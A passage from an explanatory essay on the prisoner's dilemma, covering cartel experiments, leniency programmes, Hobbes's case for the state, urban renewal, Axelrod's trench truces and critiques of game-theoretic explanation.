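| Van der Iest and colleagues | Another student | 39% | 18% | Falls |
| Haucap and colleagues | Another participant | 52% | 38% | Rises |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy | A student organisation | 37% | 48% | Falls |
| Delaney and Jacobson | People in the same room | 47% | 25% | Falls |
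| Delaney and Jacobson | People in another room | 47% | 43% | Falls |

Repetition alone doesn't explain the differences, because Delaney and Jacobson's groups stayed together for eight rounds and still gave much less when the victims were nearby. Distance might explain them, since harm to an organisation or to people in another room didn't reduce cooperation significantly, and a cartel's customers are usually distant too. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and students playing for small sums may behave differently from managers who set prices.

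People seem to prefer a harmless way of helping their group if they have one. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv showed this in 2008 with a game between two groups. Members could give money to either of two pots. Both pots benefited their own group equally, but one also took money from the other group. Almost all the money they gave went to the harmless pot. When the members of a group could talk beforehand, they gave more to the harmless pot but not to the harmful one.

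The well owners cannot benefit as a group without harming others, because they can raise their joint profit only by making their customers pay more. Real firms sometimes can, for example through joint research that lowers their costs. But the finding gives little reassurance about cartels, since research on conflict between groups has also found that people may give more to their own group when doing so harms another group.

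### Outsiders who make offers

The outsiders in these experiments could only wait for the result, unlike Tucker's prosecutor. Dijkstra and van Assen (2016), in *Social Dilemmas as Exchange Dilemmas*, argue that many real outsiders also try to make the players defect. An oil buyer can offer an OPEC member a good price to sell more than its quota. Fishermen in Turkey's Bay of Izmir, whom Ostrom studied, had easy access to markets and found it harder to limit their catch than fishermen in Bodrum, who lacked that access.

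In one experiment, two players could each sell to a buyer, but each sale cost the other player money. Cooperating meant refusing to sell. On the average terms they agreed with the buyer, one player ended up about 18 points worse off than if neither had sold and the other about 52, while the buyer gained about 15. Yet the players refused to sell only 21 percent of the time, and only 11 percent in a version with two buyers. By comparison, a review of earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments found an average cooperation rate of 47 percent.

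The buyers didn't know about the harm, and it didn't lead them to offer better terms. Dijkstra and van Assen suggest that the players saw a sale as cooperation with the buyer and gave less thought to each other. This is plausible, but their two experiments had only 24 and 16 participants, and the 47 percent comes from quite different games. Even when sales did no harm, about 10 percent of them fell through, so some of the apparent cooperation may have been failed haggling.

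### Adding outsiders to the table

A defender of the prisoner's dilemma can answer that the model lets us count outsiders, most simply by writing their payoffs in each cell, as in the table with the treasury. This corrects the mistaken assumption that what is better for both players is better for everyone, and it distinguishes the cartel from the fishery. It doesn't change what the players do unless they care about the outsiders.

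If the owners do care about their customers, the game may change. Suppose each owner values a dollar to a customer as much as w dollars to herself. Collusion is then worth 1,800 + 1,800w to her, and competition is worth 1,600 + 3,200w. She prefers competition if w is greater than 1/7. Two owners who care this much aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because they both prefer to compete, with each making 40 gallons.

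We can also treat the outsiders as players with moves of their own. Suppose the customers can dig a public well for $5,000 a week and pump all the water they want. The water is worth $7,200 to them, so they would gain $2,200. This is more than the $1,800 they gain when both firms make 30 gallons, but less than they gain if either firm makes 40. They will therefore dig only if the firms collude. R then falls from $1,800 to zero, so the firms no longer earn more by colluding than by competing. The customers would still have to agree on how to pay for the well.

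Neither method determines whom to count. Suppose that pumping dries up a river and that each gallon costs the farmers along it $60. After subtracting the farmers' losses, the total is $1,800 when both firms make 30 gallons, $1,750 when one makes 40 and the other 30, and $1,600 when both make 40. Counting the farmers makes the cartel the best of the three outcomes, although it was the worst for the owners and customers together.

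It can even be unclear whether an outsider gains or loses when the players cooperate. Van der Iest and colleagues wrote that consumers benefit when fishermen limit their catch, because this protects the supply of fish. Dijkstra and van Assen wrote that consumers want the fishermen to catch more, because limits make fish scarce. People who buy fish this week may gain from overfishing, while people who want to buy it in twenty years will lose. Whoever draws up the table has to decide how much weight to give each group.

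Adding up the payoffs doesn't always settle the matter, either. In Tucker's story the total is zero whether or not the men confess. Anyone who thinks they should confess must believe that some payoffs matter more than others, or care about something besides the payoffs, such as whether the men committed the crime.

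## What part does the state play in these games?

Governments forbid rival firms to fix prices, tax people to pay for roads and defence, and decide whether someone may make a neighbour stop a harmful activity. They do this largely by changing payoffs, since a fine or a reward can make a tempting choice worse than the alternative.

The state can affect these games even by refusing to act. If the two well owners could sue each other for pumping more than 30 gallons, neither would be tempted to, and the dilemma would disappear. British and American courts generally refused to enforce such contracts to limit output. Germany's highest court upheld them in 1897, and Germany became known for its cartels.

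### A race to confess

Most competition authorities now offer leniency, reducing or waiving the fine for the first cartel member to confess. According to the OECD, 61 of the 66 jurisdictions it surveys have such a programme.

Suppose two firms once fixed prices and have since stopped. The fine is 100 each, and the authority has a 10 percent chance of finding the evidence without their help. If both stay silent, each expects to lose 10. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and avoiding the fine, so each expects to lose 50.

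| | Second firm stays silent | Second firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm stays silent** | −10, −10 | −100, 0 |
| **First firm confesses** | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

A firm's payoff is 0 if it alone confesses (T), −10 if neither firm does (R), −50 if both do (P) and −100 if only the other does (S). By offering leniency, the authority has therefore created a prisoner's dilemma, much as the prosecutor did for Tucker's two prisoners. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay the full 100 and could never gain by it.

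A firm whose cartel is still running has more to lose by confessing. Suppose each firm expects another 60 in profit as long as neither confesses. This raises the payoff for mutual silence (R) to 50 for each firm and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. R is now higher than T, the payoff for confessing while the other firm stays silent. The game is therefore a stag hunt, and each firm should stay silent if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

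Raising the fine makes this trust harder to sustain. With a fine of 200, a firm should stay silent only if it is at least 71 percent sure its partner will too. Even if the authority has no chance of finding the cartel on its own, doubling the fine from 100 to 200 raises the required confidence from 45 to 63 percent.

In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) found in the laboratory that, under leniency, high fines strongly discouraged cartels even when the authority could not detect them itself. The main reason seemed to be that players feared their partners would cheat and report them.

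### Fewer cartels, but not always lower prices

The same research team had already tested whether leniency also lowers prices. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments in which 390 people in Stockholm and Rome set prices from 0 to 12 in pairs. In a single round, the equilibrium price was 3, at which each player earned 100. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but either could earn 296 by cutting the price to 7, which left the other with 20. After each round there was an 85 percent chance of meeting the same partner again, well above the 59 percent needed for a grim-trigger strategy to sustain a price of 9.

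Before setting prices, two players could agree to open a window on their screens and settle on a minimum price. This counted as forming a cartel. In the versions with fines, the authority had a 10 percent chance of discovering a cartel in each round, and fined both members 200 if it did. Under leniency, a player who alone reported the cartel paid nothing, and if both reported it, each paid half the fine. In another version, a player who alone reported the cartel also received the partner's fine as a reward.

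| | Cartels legal | Fines only | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Leniency more than halved the share of pairs in a cartel, but the overall average price was about the same as when cartels were legal, because the remaining cartels charged more. With fines alone, the average price was higher than with no law, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

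In the version with fines alone, players used the authority to punish partners who undercut the agreed price. The victim could report the cartel, which cost both players 200, and victims did so 29 percent of the time. When the researchers removed this option in Rome, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. So the threat of a fine helped players enforce the agreements it was meant to prevent. Players also reported partners they would never meet again, just as players in the token game paid to fine free riders.

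Under leniency, 70 percent of players who undercut their partner secretly reported the cartel at the same time. Pairs almost never formed another cartel after such a betrayal, and their prices stayed low. This may have discouraged cheating in the cartels that survived. The average of 7.02 is somewhat inflated because a pair stopped counting as a cartel once somebody reported it, so the average leaves out the price war that followed. In the first round of a new cartel, the average price was 6.7 under leniency, 7.0 with fines alone and 5.9 when cartels were legal.

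Rewards for reporting worked best. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round. Two partners could have taken turns collecting the reward and broken even on the fines, but no pair did. Most players who formed a cartel seem to have wanted to trick their partner.

A two-move payoff table can't predict these effects on prices. *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* points out that prisoner's dilemma models of leniency fix the cartel's price in advance. Real firms can change their price, perhaps enough to make the cartel stable again.

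Real firms can also talk more freely than these players could. In a similar experiment by Dijkstra and Haan, participants could write whatever they liked to each other. They built trust, settled conflicts, and rarely cheated or reported, even with leniency available. Members of real cartels often know one another well, so an experiment that limits players to naming prices may exaggerate how easily leniency divides a cartel.

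### Confessions outside the laboratory

The United States made its leniency programme more generous in 1993. Hammond (2000), then a Justice Department official, credited the revised programme in a speech, *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through an Effective Leniency Program*, with cracking more international cartels in five years than all the department's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations. But the number of cartels caught doesn't show how many remain undetected.

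Researchers therefore look at how the number of discoveries changes over time. A leniency programme that works should first cause a burst of discoveries, as members of existing cartels confess, and then a decline, as fewer firms form new ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested such a model on every American cartel indictment over twenty years. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. In the same year, Steffen Brenner found no clear effect from the European Union's first programme, which began in 1996.

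Another clue is how long discovered cartels had lasted. If leniency makes the weakest cartels collapse at once, those the authorities find soon afterwards should be unusually old. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) compares cartel cases in the EU, which introduced leniency in 1996, with cases in Spain, which did so only in 2008. The average duration of discovered cartels roughly doubled at first, then fell to about half its original level among cartels formed under the new rules. This suggests that leniency makes cartels less stable, but the evidence doesn't cover cartels that remain undiscovered.

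Firms have applied for leniency less often since then, either because they are less willing to confess or because they have less to confess. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, reported that applications in OECD countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021. The decline began well before the pandemic. Applications then recovered, and the OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, but they fell by 20 percent in 2024. The OECD's yearly figures, which exclude the United States, imply that the 2024 total was still more than a third below the 2015 total.

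Lapenta doubts that fewer applications mean fewer cartels, since studies in Europe and the United States suggest that a large and fairly stable share of cartels goes undetected. Authorities may also have come to rely too much on confessions. All but two of the European Commission's cartel investigations that led to decisions between 2006 and 2017 started with a firm seeking immunity. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks*, a Justice Department speech, Powers called the fear of detection one of the cornerstones of leniency, along with severe penalties and predictable rules. Firms have little reason to confess if they believe an authority won't look for cartels on its own.

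Lawsuits by customers are another possible cause. Suppose that any firm known to have been in the cartel must also pay 20 in damages, even if it was the first to confess. If the two firms have stopped fixing prices and both stay silent, each now has an expected loss of 12, while a firm that confesses alone loses 20. R is higher than T again, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. A government that wants both confessions and compensation for customers may therefore have to protect the first confessor from some claims.

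### Hobbes's case for government

When the players are citizens instead of firms, philosophers have more often wanted the state to end the dilemma. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without government. Each would have reason to attack others before they attacked him, and anyone who kept his side of a bargain first couldn't be sure that the other person would keep his. Farming and trade would be pointless, and life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes concluded that everyone should agree to obey a ruler strong enough to punish people who break their word. Later philosophers, including David Gauthier, restated the argument as a prisoner's dilemma.

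In the token game, a fine of 13 tokens for not giving would outweigh the 12 that a player gains by free riding, so giving would become the dominant move. All four players would then give, and nobody would pay the fine. A tax of 20 tokens would have the same effect. Every player would vote for the fine, so this argument for coercion doesn't assume that the government knows better than people what is good for them.

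Hobbes's account doesn't fit the dilemma perfectly. He named distrust as one of the main causes of war, and a person who attacks only out of fear is in something closer to a stag hunt. He also argued that breaking a promise is foolish because nobody will want a known cheat as an ally. This is a reason to keep promises even without a ruler, at least for people who expect to need allies again.

Michael Taylor built on this reasoning in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), where he argued that the case for the state wrongly treats social life as a game that people play once. He thought repeated dealings were most likely to sustain cooperation in small, stable communities where people can see what their neighbours do.

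Players in a large group don't need to be much more patient than players in a small one. The grim-trigger threshold in the four-person token game is 12/24, or 0.5. It rises only to about 0.62 with a thousand players, if each token given still produces 1.6 tokens for the group to divide. But grim trigger requires everyone to stop giving as soon as one person does, so a single mistake could end cooperation. Taylor's argument therefore works much better for a village than for a country, unless the country consists of groups that can each watch their own members.

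Taylor also objected that Hobbes took people's characters as given. A government that settles every dispute may leave neighbours with less practice at settling their own, and so make itself more necessary. He compared the state to an addictive drug. *How We Frame Negotiations Matters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the similar worry that people who rely on institutions to make others trustworthy may lose their own capacity for trust.

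Some experiments support this concern. In rural Colombia, Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues asked villagers to play a game about collecting firewood from a shared forest. Villagers who faced a weakly enforced official limit soon behaved more selfishly than villagers who had no limit but could talk to one another. This is evidence against weak rules imposed from outside, not against the state in general. Taylor's broader claim is hard to test because nearly everyone lives under a government.

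### Who pays for the enforcer?

Hobbes's solution has a further problem, because a ruler who protects everyone is also a public good. Suppose the thousand players could hire a watchman to make everyone give. Each would gain 12 tokens from universal giving and pay 5 towards the watchman's wages. If the watchman's work depends on how much the group pays him, a player who refuses to pay saves 5 tokens and loses only about 0.012 from slightly weaker enforcement, so everyone would rather let the others pay.

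This is the second-order free-rider problem. The players could fine anyone who doesn't pay the watchman, but someone would then have to impose those fines. Fehr and Gächter's players faced the same difficulty when they fined one another directly.

The second problem may be easier to solve than the original one. Keeping 20 tokens saves a player almost 20, but refusing to pay the watchman saves only 5, so a sense of duty too weak to make players contribute the 20 may be strong enough to make them pay the 5. Punishment also costs little once people expect it, because few of them break the rules.

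People in experiments create and pay for enforcement. In a 1986 study by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, participants could pay into a fund that punished low contributors. People who distrusted others gave little to the shared good but contributed more to this fund. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose in each round between a group that allowed fines and one that didn't. Only about a third chose fines at first, but nearly everyone did by the end. In both experiments, the researchers carried out the punishments honestly and for free, which a real government can't be counted on to do.

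An enforcer can also profit from the job. Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who controls a territory has reason to take only part of each harvest and keep other thieves away, so that there is something to take next year. Such a ruler could establish order without anyone contributing to a common fund. The official in Törbel who kept half of each fine had a milder form of the same incentive.

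But this leaves the ruler free to take most of the gain. If he demands 11 of the 12 tokens that each player gains when everyone gives, each player is still one token better off than without him. John Locke objected that people wouldn't escape from foxes only to be eaten by lions. Restraining a ruler takes effort and sometimes courage, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so here too each person may leave it to others.

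### Rebuilding cities for their owners

Between neighbours, the state decides who has which rights. When one neighbour's noise does more harm than good, the other can stop it without bargaining if they have a right to quiet. If the noisy neighbour has a right to make noise, the other can get quiet only by paying for it. The state's decision therefore matters most when people find it hard to make deals.

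Davis and Whinston explained that a city could force the owners in a decayed area to sell, then resell the lots to developers who promised to build. Each developer would know that the neighbouring lots would improve too, which would solve the owners' coordination problem.

They proposed that a project should go ahead only if the money from selling the lots, plus the value of any increase in property taxes, exceeded the city's costs, including help for families who had to move. Good projects would make a profit and need no federal subsidy. They also warned that clearing slums would not get rid of them, because people who couldn't afford better homes would have to live cheaply somewhere else.

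The federal programme, which began in 1949, instead paid at least two thirds of a city's loss from buying, clearing and reselling land. By 1974, when new funding ended, the government had approved more than 2,100 projects with grants worth about $53 billion in 2009 dollars.

Collins and Shester (2011), in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*, report that by June 1966 approved projects had cleared or were due to clear more than 400,000 homes. Over 300,000 families had to move, and about 54 percent of them were nonwhite. Cities planned to use only 35 percent of the cleared land for housing.

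Owners were paid for their buildings, but tenants had nothing to sell. In Davis and Whinston's example, if each owner has $200,000 invested, rebuilding raises their combined income by $12,000 a year. Suppose twenty families have to leave and each loses $700 a year through higher rent or a longer journey to work, for a total of $14,000. Rebuilding would then solve the owners' dilemma but leave the owners and former tenants together $2,000 a year worse off.

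Collins and Shester studied whether the programme helped cities as a whole. A simple comparison could mislead, because cities in decline may have applied for more money. They therefore used differences in when states passed the laws that cities needed to take part fully, which some states did much later than others. In a sample of 458 cities, they estimate that an extra $100 of grants per resident raised the median property value in 1980 by 6.9 percent and median family income by 2.4 percent. The median city received $122 per resident.

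They found no sign that cities had achieved this simply by driving out poorer people. Cities with more funding did not end up with a better-educated population or a smaller share of black residents. In rural counties, which the programme would hardly have affected, an early state law made no difference to incomes or property values.

The gains were much weaker in the counties around these cities, so some of the growth may have come at the expense of nearby areas. Collins and Shester also acknowledge that property values leave out what displaced families lost. The estimates indicate that the programme was more successful than its reputation suggests, but they don't show that its benefits outweighed the harm.

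The Great Boston Fire of 1872 provides a cleaner test of whether owners hold one another back. It destroyed much of the business district, so the owners there could no longer keep their old buildings. In a 2017 study, Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston found that land values in the burned area then rose by about as much as all the destroyed buildings had been worth, and that nearby land gained value too. This supports Davis and Whinston's view that owners benefit when their neighbours rebuild, although the study doesn't establish that each owner would have refused to rebuild regardless of what the others did.

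Cities may be able to get some of these benefits without clearing whole districts. Collins and Shester cite a study of a newer programme in Richmond, Virginia, which concentrated public investment in a few neighbourhoods. Land there gained roughly five dollars in value for every dollar spent. Rising land values can still raise rents, so the calculation needs to include the effect on tenants even if nobody forces them to leave.

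### Payoffs that already include the law

*How We Frame Negotiations Matters* argues that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out the social forces that discourage cheating, from disapproving looks to the justice system. Even Tucker's prisoners might worry about revenge. The essay also argues that people who take the bare model at face value may conclude that selfishness is rational and cooperation is naive.

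The essay also quotes a good reply, from a comment about lending money. Suppose a bank lends someone 100, which he turns into 130, and he owes 110. If he repays, he keeps 20 and the bank gains 10. If he doesn't, he keeps all 130 and the bank loses 100. If the bank has no way to make him pay, it refuses the loan and neither gains anything. But if a court would make him pay the debt plus 20 in costs, refusing to repay would leave him with nothing, so he repays and the bank can lend. We need the version without a court to see what the court contributes.

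This is a good defence of using the model to study one rule at a time, but it doesn't show that people would behave as they do in the bare model if the law disappeared. In Shasta County, making ranchers liable for stray cattle hardly changed anything, because neighbours already expected one another to control their animals. Someone using a model with neither law nor custom would have predicted careless ranchers in the open range, and would have credited the law for their care where the range was closed.

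Adding a penalty does not always make the forbidden behaviour less rewarding. In the cartel experiment, fines without leniency gave players a new way to punish cheats and so keep prices high. To predict a law's effect, we have to know who can invoke it and what else people can do to one another. The wartime collapse of Dow's bromine agreement is a rare case in which one sanction disappeared and little seems to have replaced it.

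## Does calling something a prisoner's dilemma explain it?

Social scientists and philosophers published almost 16,000 articles on the prisoner's dilemma between 1960 and the early 2010s. The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova argue in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (2015) that this work has explained very few real events.

Northcott and Alexandrova take an explanation to be a claim about causes. Someone who says that two firms cut their prices because they were in a prisoner's dilemma is claiming that the firms' payoffs, beliefs and rationality together caused the cuts, and that different payoffs would have led to something else. To support the claim, a researcher has to show that the payoffs were in the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma and that nothing missing from the payoff table would change the result. Northcott and Alexandrova found that few writers try to show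 this. Their example is a price war between two petrol stations, which resembles the dilemma in some respects but not in others. Each station can choose among many prices and can match a cut it sees across the road within minutes. Whoever applies the model has to explain why such differences don't matter. Green and Porter's work on railway price wars dealt with complications like these, but it needed a much richer model than a table with four cells.

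### Truces in the trenches

It is hard to prove that good explanations are rare, so Northcott and Alexandrova examine the most famous candidate closely. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain informal truces on the Western Front in the First World War. Soldiers in opposing trenches held their fire at mealtimes, left certain places alone or limited their shelling, although their commanders wanted them to fight. Axelrod took most of his facts from a 1980 history by Ashworth, who used letters, archives and interviews with veterans.

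Axelrod argued that each side did better in the short run by shooting, whatever the enemy did, but that both preferred mutual restraint to constant fire. The same units faced each other for long periods, so either could punish a breach. He thought the soldiers behaved roughly like players of "tit for tat", a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, which had won computer tournaments he organised.

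Much of the history fits the model. Soldiers answered a breach with limited retaliation. Gunners showed their accuracy by hitting an empty barn, which made the threat of retaliation credible without hurting anyone. When new troops arrived, the experienced soldiers taught them the local rules, so the game continued with new players.

Axelrod's best evidence is how the truces ended. Headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. A successful raid brought back prisoners and a failed one left casualties, so soldiers couldn't pretend to have carried one out. Each raid provoked another, and the truces collapsed. As with Dow Chemical's bromine agreement, when the conditions for cooperation changed, behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts.

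But Ashworth also estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and most of the front had none even before the raids increased. The repeated dilemma doesn't explain why one stretch of trench was quiet and the next was not. Ashworth's explanation is that truces arose overwhelmingly between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives.

Other details fit poorly too. Retaliation was typically about three times as heavy as the breach, rather than equal to it. Breaches were also common, although two players of tit for tat would never breach a truce. Soldiers had to find ways to stop the retaliation from escalating, and they came to feel that keeping a truce was right. Axelrod acknowledged that the simplest way to model this feeling would be to change the payoffs, which might make it a different game.

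A table with one row of moves for each army also leaves out what happened within the armies. Infantrymen couldn't easily hit the enemy's distant guns. When the guns shelled them, they persuaded their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who pressed the enemy's gunners to stop. This worked better than attacking the guns.

Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, objects that players of tit for tat begin by cooperating, which the two armies did not. He also doubts that tit for tat is as successful as Axelrod thought. When another researcher reran the tournament's evolutionary simulation, a mixture of strategies survived, and tit for tat made up only just over a sixth of it. Binmore describes a strategy he calls "tat for tit", which starts by defecting and switches to cooperation once the other player has defected too. Two players who use it fight for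 one round and then stop. This looks more like the front, though it still doesn't explain why so many units never stopped.

Northcott and Alexandrova argue that the soldiers already understood the logic Axelrod describes, which weakens the defence of his account as an incomplete guide to what matters. One soldier, who saw without game theory why raids threatened the truces, wrote a short story in which British troops, ordered to raid, offer the Germans money and a stray dog in return for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse but hand over a dead comrade on condition that he gets a decent burial. Headquarters receives its proof of a raid, and nobody is hurt.

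Northcott and Alexandrova are convincing about where truces arose and how they began. Their case is weaker on why truces lasted and why raids ended them, since reciprocity is also part of Ashworth's explanation. They concede that one example doesn't prove much, but say there are few others to examine. Biologists have also struggled to find examples. A 1995 review found no case of cooperation between unrelated animals in which the payoffs were known to be those of a prisoner's dilemma, and a 2002 review accepted only one natural example, a virus.

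### What the story adds to the table

The historian of economics Mary Morgan, who wrote *Model Situations, Typical Cases, and Exemplary Narratives* (2012) about the dilemma's role in economics, thinks the story is part of the model. Northcott and Alexandrova report that she identifies three components: a table with two moves for each player, the inequalities between the payoffs, and a narrative. The narrative gives the players reasons for their actions, and researchers use it to judge whether a real situation is of the same type.

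The story at RAND was originally about Puccini's opera *Tosca*, in which the heroine promises herself to a police chief if he fakes her lover's execution. He secretly orders a real one, and she stabs him. The payoffs can be the same as the prisoners', but *Tosca* will lead readers to look for broken bargains, while the prisoners' story will lead them to look for people who can't talk to each other.

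Binmore took the opposite view in 1994, writing that such stories are mainly "a reminder about who gets what payoff". This is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't tell us how to apply the model. Hume's two neighbours have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but we learn from the story that they can watch each other dig.

In *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008) amend Morgan's account by arguing that the theory offers several ways to solve a game and that the story helps us choose among them. Their example is a chain store that faces a new local competitor in one town after another. If we reason backwards from the last town, the chain should never start a price war, because fighting costs more than sharing the market. The economist Reinhard Selten, who devised the example, accepted the logic but said he would fight the early competitors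 to frighten off the rest. The payoffs alone don't settle whether he was right, because that depends on how real competitors think.

### Cases that fit another game

In *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, McAdams (2009) argues that lawyers often choose the wrong game. When he searched a database of law publications in August 2008, he found 3,051 that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and only 243 that mentioned the stag hunt, chicken or the battle of the sexes.

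One of his examples is a bank run, which several articles call a classic prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people each have £100 in a sound bank. If both leave their money there, each has £105 at the end of the year. If only one withdraws, that person gets £100 and the other is left with £40, because the bank has to sell its assets cheaply. If both withdraw, each gets £70. R (£105) is higher than T (£100), so this is a stag hunt.

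With these figures, a depositor should stay only if she thinks the other is at least 86 percent likely to stay, so a modest doubt can start a run. But most banks are stable most of the time, whereas depositors in a prisoner's dilemma would always run. As in any stag hunt, a credible assurance that the other depositor will stay is enough to stop the run.

McAdams even found scholars, and a judge, who got the prisoners' story wrong. In their versions, both men go free if both keep quiet, and a man who confesses alone serves a year, so each would rather keep quiet if the other does. In Tucker's version, both men also go free if neither confesses, but a man who confesses alone gets a reward, which makes confessing alone better for him than joint silence (T > R).

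He suggests two reasons why lawyers are drawn to the dilemma. It has a single equilibrium, unlike the stag hunt, which has two, so a writer can predict what people will do without studying their history or culture. And a law that punishes defection is easy to defend because it makes both players better off, at least if we leave out the customers and other outsiders. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, any solution favours one side.

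McAdams sees some use for the prisoner's dilemma. He accepts that real examples are common and that legal penalties often solve them. Northcott and Alexandrova would go further in criticizing it, because replacing it with another simple game still means relying on the same kind of model.

### Assumptions about rational choice

In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae (2015) describes several ways a captured suspect might reason. A trained commando stays silent out of duty. A second suspect thinks of the pair as a team and stays silent because the team does best if both do. A third expects his partner to reason exactly as he does, so he stays silent too. A fourth would stay silent if he were sure of his partner, but confesses out of fear. A fifth confesses because this shortens his sentence whatever his partner does. Amadae writes that most game theorists endorse only the fifth suspect's reasoning.

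The case for confessing assumes that the players care only about outcomes and not how they are achieved, that each maximises individually, and that promises don't matter in themselves. Researchers who apply the model also tend to use something measurable, such as money or years in prison, to represent everything the players value. Amadae argues that the case fails if the players reject any of these assumptions. She also worries that students who learn the model will come to see promises and solidarity as irrational.

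In her Cold War example, the United States and the Soviet Union were in a prisoner's dilemma if each most wanted to be the only armed power, and in a stag hunt if each most wanted both to disarm but feared being the only one to do so. Both would build weapons in either case, so we can't tell from the weapons which game it was. We would need to know whether each would disarm if it had a guarantee that the other would.

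Her criticism seems to apply more to common practice than to the definition of the game, since payoffs can include guilt or concern for others. But concern for others doesn't always remove the dilemma. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, Pettit imagines two prisoners who each care only about the other's sentence. The prosecutor tells each man that confessing will shorten his partner's sentence, whatever the partner does. Both confess out of kindness and serve three quarters of the full term instead of a quarter. Pettit argues that the dilemma depends on the players having different goals. If both men wanted to minimise their combined time in prison, they would both refuse to confess.

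### The option to walk away

Tucker's prisoners can't leave the game, but people can often refuse to deal with someone they don't trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma, in which either player can stay out and both then receive a payoff between P and R. Suppose that T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, and that staying out is worth 2. These are one player's payoffs:

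| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Stay out** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, but staying out is now the best reply to a defector, so defection is no longer dominant. Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium either, because each player would gain by leaving. The equilibrium is for both to stay out.

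The option not to play doesn't give a selfish player a reason to cooperate, since defecting is never worse than cooperating. It can still help people who cooperate for other reasons. The political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes started from evidence that people judge others by themselves. People who intend to cooperate are therefore more likely than those who intend to cheat to expect cooperation and agree to play.

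Suppose half of a population are cooperators and half are defectors. If everyone has to play, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3. Now suppose people may stay out, and all the cooperators still play but only one defector in ten does. Cooperators then earn 2.4 on average and defectors about 2.1. The defectors who stay out do so because they are pessimistic, and they would have earned more by playing.

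In experiments published in 1993, Orbell and Dawes found that people earned more on average when they could choose not to play. Those who intended to cooperate gained from having this option, while those who intended to defect generally lost. A researcher who leaves the option out of the payoff table could therefore be wrong about both what people do and who does well. The option matters more in some relationships than in others. A beekeeper can take the hives to another grower, but two growers with adjoining orchards can't easily avoid each other.

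### Defences of the model

The prisoner's dilemma can be useful even when it doesn't explain a particular event. It shows that people can each choose sensibly and all end up worse off. One consistent example is enough to refute the idea that pursuing private interests always serves the common good, whether or not anyone finds the same payoffs outside a laboratory. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis "trivial" and defends it against people who try to show that rational players would cooperate.

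Experimenters also use the model as a benchmark. They know what a player who cares only about money would do in the token game, so they can measure how far real players depart from it. Northcott and Alexandrova object that most of this research is about things outside the model, such as friendship between the players, and that the results may not carry over to firms or soldiers. The second objection is serious, but the first hardly counts against using the model as a benchmark, since researchers need one to measure how much difference friendship makes.

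Pettit defends the model because it "gives us good questions to ask". When people cooperate in what looks like a dilemma, the model prompts researchers to compare them with similar people who don't. On the Western Front, this means asking why some units made truces and others didn't. Researchers can get that question from the model, but Ashworth found the answer in regimental records. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that the dilemma has sometimes helped in this way, for example in research on how entrepreneurs deal with investors. They worry that researchers spend too much effort refining the model and too little on the records. Ostrom likewise thought researchers had to study actual commons.

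Some economists defend the model by defining a preference as nothing more than a choice, an approach known as revealed preference. If a man stays silent where we expected him to confess, he has shown that he prefers silence. T was therefore not higher than R for him, and he wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. No behaviour can then refute the claim that people defect in a one-shot dilemma.

If we defend the model this way, it predicts little. We find out whether the man was in a dilemma only after he has chosen, when we no longer need a prediction. We could still use someone's past choices to predict that he would cooperate in a repeated game and defect in a single one. Northcott and Alexandrova accept this, but reply that such predictions often fail because so many other things affect behaviour. They add that an account of the trenches without fear or trust would lose most of what makes Ashworth's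 history convincing.

### A test for a proposed case

Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer list what anyone who builds a game has to specify: the players, their choices, whether they choose at once or in turn, and their payoffs. To claim that the game explains a real case, a researcher also needs evidence. We can therefore test a proposed case with four questions:

1. Who are the players?
2. What can each of them do, and when?
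3. How does each rank the outcomes?
4. What evidence shows this ranking?

Suppose a town has two garden shops that both open on Sundays, and both owners complain that they gain nothing from it. If both closed on Sundays, each would earn £1,000 a week. Opening costs a shop £150 in wages, and a shop that opens alone takes £300 from its rival. The first row of the table uses these figures, and each other row changes one assumption.

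| Assumption | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
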